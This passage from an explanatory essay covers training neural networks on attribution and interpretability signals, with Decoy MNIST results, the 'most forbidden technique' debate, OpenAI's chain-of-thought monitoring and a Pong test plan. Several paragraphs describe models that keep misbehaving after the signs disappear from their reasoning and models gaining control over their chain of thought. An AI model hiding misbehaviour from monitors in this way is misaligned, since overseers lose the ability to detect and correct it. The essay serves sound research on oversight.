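In Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with misleading grey patches, the wrong region is the 4-by-4-pixel patch. If 4 of its 16 pixels are active, WR is 25%. Unlike the overlap score, WR doesn't depend on how much of the total attribution the region receives. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a WR of zero doesn't prove that the network uses the right reasons.

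The table shows five of the networks. One has no correction, two have a penalty for attributions on the patch, one has a loss term that rewards attributions on the digit, and one was trained on extra copies of the images with the patch randomised.

| Training on Decoy MNIST | Test accuracy | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
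| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the digit | 96.6% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Copies with a randomised patch | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

The improvement carries over only partly to other explainers. Penalising input gradients removed the patch completely from the gradient maps, and reduced WR by about two thirds under Grad-CAM and almost half under LIME. Penalising Grad-CAM reduced WR by 96% under Grad-CAM, but by a little less than half under input gradients and under LIME. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the explainer used in training.

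The network trained on altered copies was trained without an explainer, and its accuracy of 98.8% matched that of a network trained on digits without patches. LIME still marked 36.9% of the patch as active, slightly more than the 32% it marked for the network with the gradient penalty. The remaining WR of 32% is therefore weak evidence that the penalised network still relied on the patch. The reading of exactly zero under input gradients is less informative, because the penalty directly reduced that number.

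Results on pictures of clothes with the same kind of patches show how explanation scores can improve while the reasons stay wrong. Without correction, test accuracy was 58.3%. The method that rewards Grad-CAM attributions on the garment left it at 58.2%, so the patches still fooled the network. But WR fell from 34.8% to 27.8% under Grad-CAM and from 57.6% to 51.4% under LIME. Someone who saw only these two drops would have concluded that the training had helped a little. Under input gradients, WR rose from 25.0% to 29.4%. The method can help, since accuracy rose by 21 points when the feedback marked only part of each garment, an odd result that may reflect how sensitive the training is.

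On the clothes, the penalty on Grad-CAM gave lower WR than the altered copies did, whether WR was measured with input gradients or Grad-CAM. But its test accuracy was also lower, at 78.6% compared with 87.7%. The network may still have used the patches, but the penalty may also have made the task itself harder to learn, since training accuracy was 90.2% compared with 99.1%.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs of skin lesions, some of which have coloured patches beside the lesion. Penalising Grad-CAM lowered WR from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, and WR also fell when measured with the other two explainers. Accuracy on test images without patches stayed at 88.4%. The researchers take the lower WR as proof that the correction is useful even when accuracy doesn't improve. The result could also mean that the patches had mattered little, or that the network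 had switched to another shortcut. In their own examples, the explanations for a network trained with a penalty on the patches highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had listed as a wrong reason.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Attributions belong to *interpretability*, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Many people who work on AI safety want to use interpretability to check whether a model is deceptive or has learned the wrong goal, but some of them object to using the same tools in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that if a technique reveals how a model produces an output, developers should train only on the output, because they need the technique to find out when the model misbehaves. He called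 training on what the technique reveals "the most forbidden technique".

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* explains the worry in terms of natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the technique detects, further training on capabilities produces new ones, and the detectable ones are removed again. After many rounds, the bad behaviours that remain are those the technique can't detect. The essay would still allow such training if developers ran their evaluations on the version from before it and published that version with the same availability as the new one. In Pong, this would mean keeping a copy of the agent from before the attribution reward was added.

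*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, accepts their argument completely, then offers a limited defence of such training that draws on compassion in the human brain. The essay on aligning deep learning systems goes further and predicts that future alignment methods will train on interpretability. But it warns that doing this carelessly can destroy people's ability to interpret the model, and it calls training a model's written reasoning to look nice "very stupid".

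Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in the outcome, argues for using such tools to shape what a model learns from each example. Its *Intentional design* says many earlier failures came from attempts to push against what gradient descent was teaching the model. An attribution reward needn't do this in the toy version of Pong, because watching the ball doesn't reduce the task reward. If the ball flickers, however, the two rewards conflict, and the easiest way to earn both may be for the agent to keep relying on the opponent in a way the attributions don't show.

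*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones in the data before training begins. People then decide which of these concepts the model should learn. The paper reports that this can reveal undesirable signals in existing preference data and reduce unwanted learning. For Pong, the equivalent would be to notice that the ball and the opponent always move together before training an agent.

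A comment under the essay on aligning deep learning systems frames the dispute as a comparison of probabilities. Let p_c be the chance that training produces a bad model that the check catches, and p_u the chance that it produces a bad model that the check misses. If the caught models are discarded, the fraction of remaining models that are bad is p_u / (1 − p_c). Training on the check is better only if it results in a smaller fraction of bad models.

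For the 100 Pong agents, p_c is 0.3 and p_u is 0.1, so discarding the thirty with low overlap scores leaves 10 bad agents out of 70, or 14%. Training on the overlap score keeps all 100 agents. The bad ones then include at least the ten that already had high scores, plus any of the other thirty whose scores rose without them learning to watch the ball. Training leaves a smaller share of bad agents than discarding only if at least 26 of the thirty learn to watch the ball.

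A second check that is never used in training narrows the gap between training on the score and discarding low scorers. Suppose that only 20 of the thirty learn to watch the ball, which leaves 20 bad agents out of 100, and that an intervention test then catches 90% of them. The designer keeps 82 agents, of which 2 are bad (2.4%). Discarding low scorers and then applying the same test leaves 61 agents, of which 1 is bad (1.6%). Training on the score therefore keeps 21 more agents, with a slightly higher share of bad ones. This supports using some signals in training and holding others back, but the second check has to stay accurate, so training must not also teach the agent to pass it.

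Keeping a check out of training is easy in Pong, where the designer can move the opponent's paddle at any time. It's harder when checking why a language model gave some advice, since there may be no single input to change. Losing an interpretability signal would therefore do more harm with a language model than in Pong.

OpenAI already withholds one such signal. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training. OpenAI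 has shown that a model can keep misbehaving after the signs disappear from its reasoning.

OpenAI also broke the rule by accident. It discovered that graders had scored the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed. Limited training on a signal may therefore do little visible harm, but these runs don't show how much would be safe.

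Leaving a signal out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over their chain of thought, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

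An attribution reward for a language model can influence the chain of thought even if no grader reads it. Saliency-R1, for example, traces saliency through the reasoning tokens, so training makes the highest-scoring reasoning more likely, whether or not it is the most honest account.

### A test plan for Pong

The designer starts with an agent that wins the normal game by following the opponent, and copies it into four groups. Each group needs several copies, because one lucky run could otherwise decide the result. The first group continues training with the task reward alone. The second also gets the attribution reward, computed from gradients. The third gets the same reward as the second, but with scrambled attributions. The fourth gets only the task reward, but plays a game in which the opponent sometimes stops following the ball. Starting from a faulty agent is a realistic test. Friedrich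 and colleagues found that four of the six methods they tried could correct a classifier after 50 rounds of misleading training.

Before and after this extra training, every agent plays a version of the game in which the opponent's paddle is invisible. The score should be near −21 beforehand, which confirms that the agent depends on seeing the opponent. If the score rises close to the agent's normal score after training, the agent can now win without seeing the opponent. If it stays low, the agent still depends on the opponent, even if its overlap score is high. An agent might also learn to use the ball only when the opponent is missing, so the designer should put the visible opponent at the wrong height and count how often the agent still reaches the ball.

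The designer can test whether the agent carries information about the opponent's position forward in its memory or in the position of its own paddle. To do this, the designer puts the opponent at the wrong height for one frame, restores it, and compares the agent's next ten moves with those in an unaltered copy of the game. If the moves differ and the agent misses the ball, the opponent's position is still influencing later decisions. If the moves differ only slightly and the paddle can still reach the ball, the agent may just be aiming its shot.

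If the reward uses gradient attributions, the designer can check the agent with a method the reward doesn't use, such as Shapley values that fill in missing features independently. The designer should compute both scores on the same recorded states and also measure the gradient score during play.

| Gradient score during play | Gradient score on recorded states | Shapley score on recorded states | Return with the opponent invisible | Likely explanation |
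|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises | The agent has learned to use the ball |
| Rises | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only the gradients have changed |
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The agent visits states with easier scores |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Unchanged | A permitted input or memory carries the information, or both methods are wrong |

The training can succeed without the Shapley score reaching 1. As with LIME on the grey patches, some attribution may fall on the opponent even when the agent has good reasons. The scores of the agents from the varied game show what to expect.

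**Scrambled attributions.** For the third group, the program calculates the overlap scores as usual, then shuffles them among the decisions in each batch. The rewards keep the same average and spread but no longer match the agent's reasons for each decision. If these agents improve as much on the intervention test as agents rewarded with the real scores, the improvement does not come from the attributions.

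Friedrich and colleagues ran a comparable test by giving the six methods arbitrary masks that covered neither the digit nor the patch. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 3.3 points with these masks and 19.9 points with correct ones. But CDEP, which penalises a region's influence as it passes through the network's layers, gained 17.8 points with the arbitrary masks and 18.2 with the correct ones. Its benefit on Decoy MNIST therefore hardly depended on where people had marked the patch.

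An attribution reward can beat its scrambled version without helping the agent, because random rewards can hurt performance, as the noise control for the attention reward showed. If the agents with real attributions beat the scrambled group but only match the group trained on the task reward alone, their lead over the scrambled group comes from the harm done by scrambling.

**A game with a varied opponent.** In the fourth group's game, the opponent stands still in 2% of rallies while the ball approaches the agent. These agents train with a motionless opponent but never an invisible one, so the invisible opponent is still an unfamiliar test. If they pass it and the agents with the attribution reward don't, then agents can learn the right reasons from the game itself, and the attribution reward failed to produce them. If both groups pass, the designer can compare how much training and computation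 each needed. If neither passes, the test may be too different from the training game, or 2% may be too little variation, so the designer should try a larger percentage of these rallies before blaming the attribution reward.
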